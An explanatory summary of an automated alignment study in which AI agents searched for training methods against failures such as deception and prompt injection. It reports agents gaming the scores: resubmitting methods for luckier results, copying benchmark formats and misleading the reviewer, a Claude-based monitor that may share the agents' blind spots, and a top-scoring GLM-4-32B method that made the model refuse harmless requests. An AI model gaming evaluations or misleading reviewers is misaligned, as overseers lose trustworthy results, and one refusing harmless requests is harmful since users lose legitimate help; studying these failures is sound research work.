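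Using several benchmarks mattered. When the agents had only one benchmark for prompt injection, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one. On two benchmarks the agents had not seen, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Searching harder had limited value. For deception and prompt injection, a method from the middle of the ranking achieved nearly all of the winner's improvement in the audit, although the researchers audited only four methods for each.

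Some agents tried to game the scores. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, some for more than one kind of cheating. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, deliberately exploiting the optimizer's curse. Ten methods copied the format of a benchmark, and eight involved misleading the reviewer. One lucky rerun ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, but none of the flagged methods became a reported result. The monitor and the agents were all Claude models, so they could share blind spots.

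The check for lost abilities was also weak. A method failed only if a score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed, even though their instruction-following scores all fell, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

A run on a larger model, GLM-4-32B, produced a clearer case of selection favouring a flaw. The agents tried to reduce ten failures at once, and Petri scored the results. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model had begun to refuse more harmless requests. Choosing by the safety score alone would therefore have selected a model that refused too much. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 had the same fault. The best method that passed the check for this fault scored 21.6.

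The researchers caught this flaw because they had anticipated it and added a measurement for it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research will also contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Separate prompts, a second grader and a matched search could all miss such errors.
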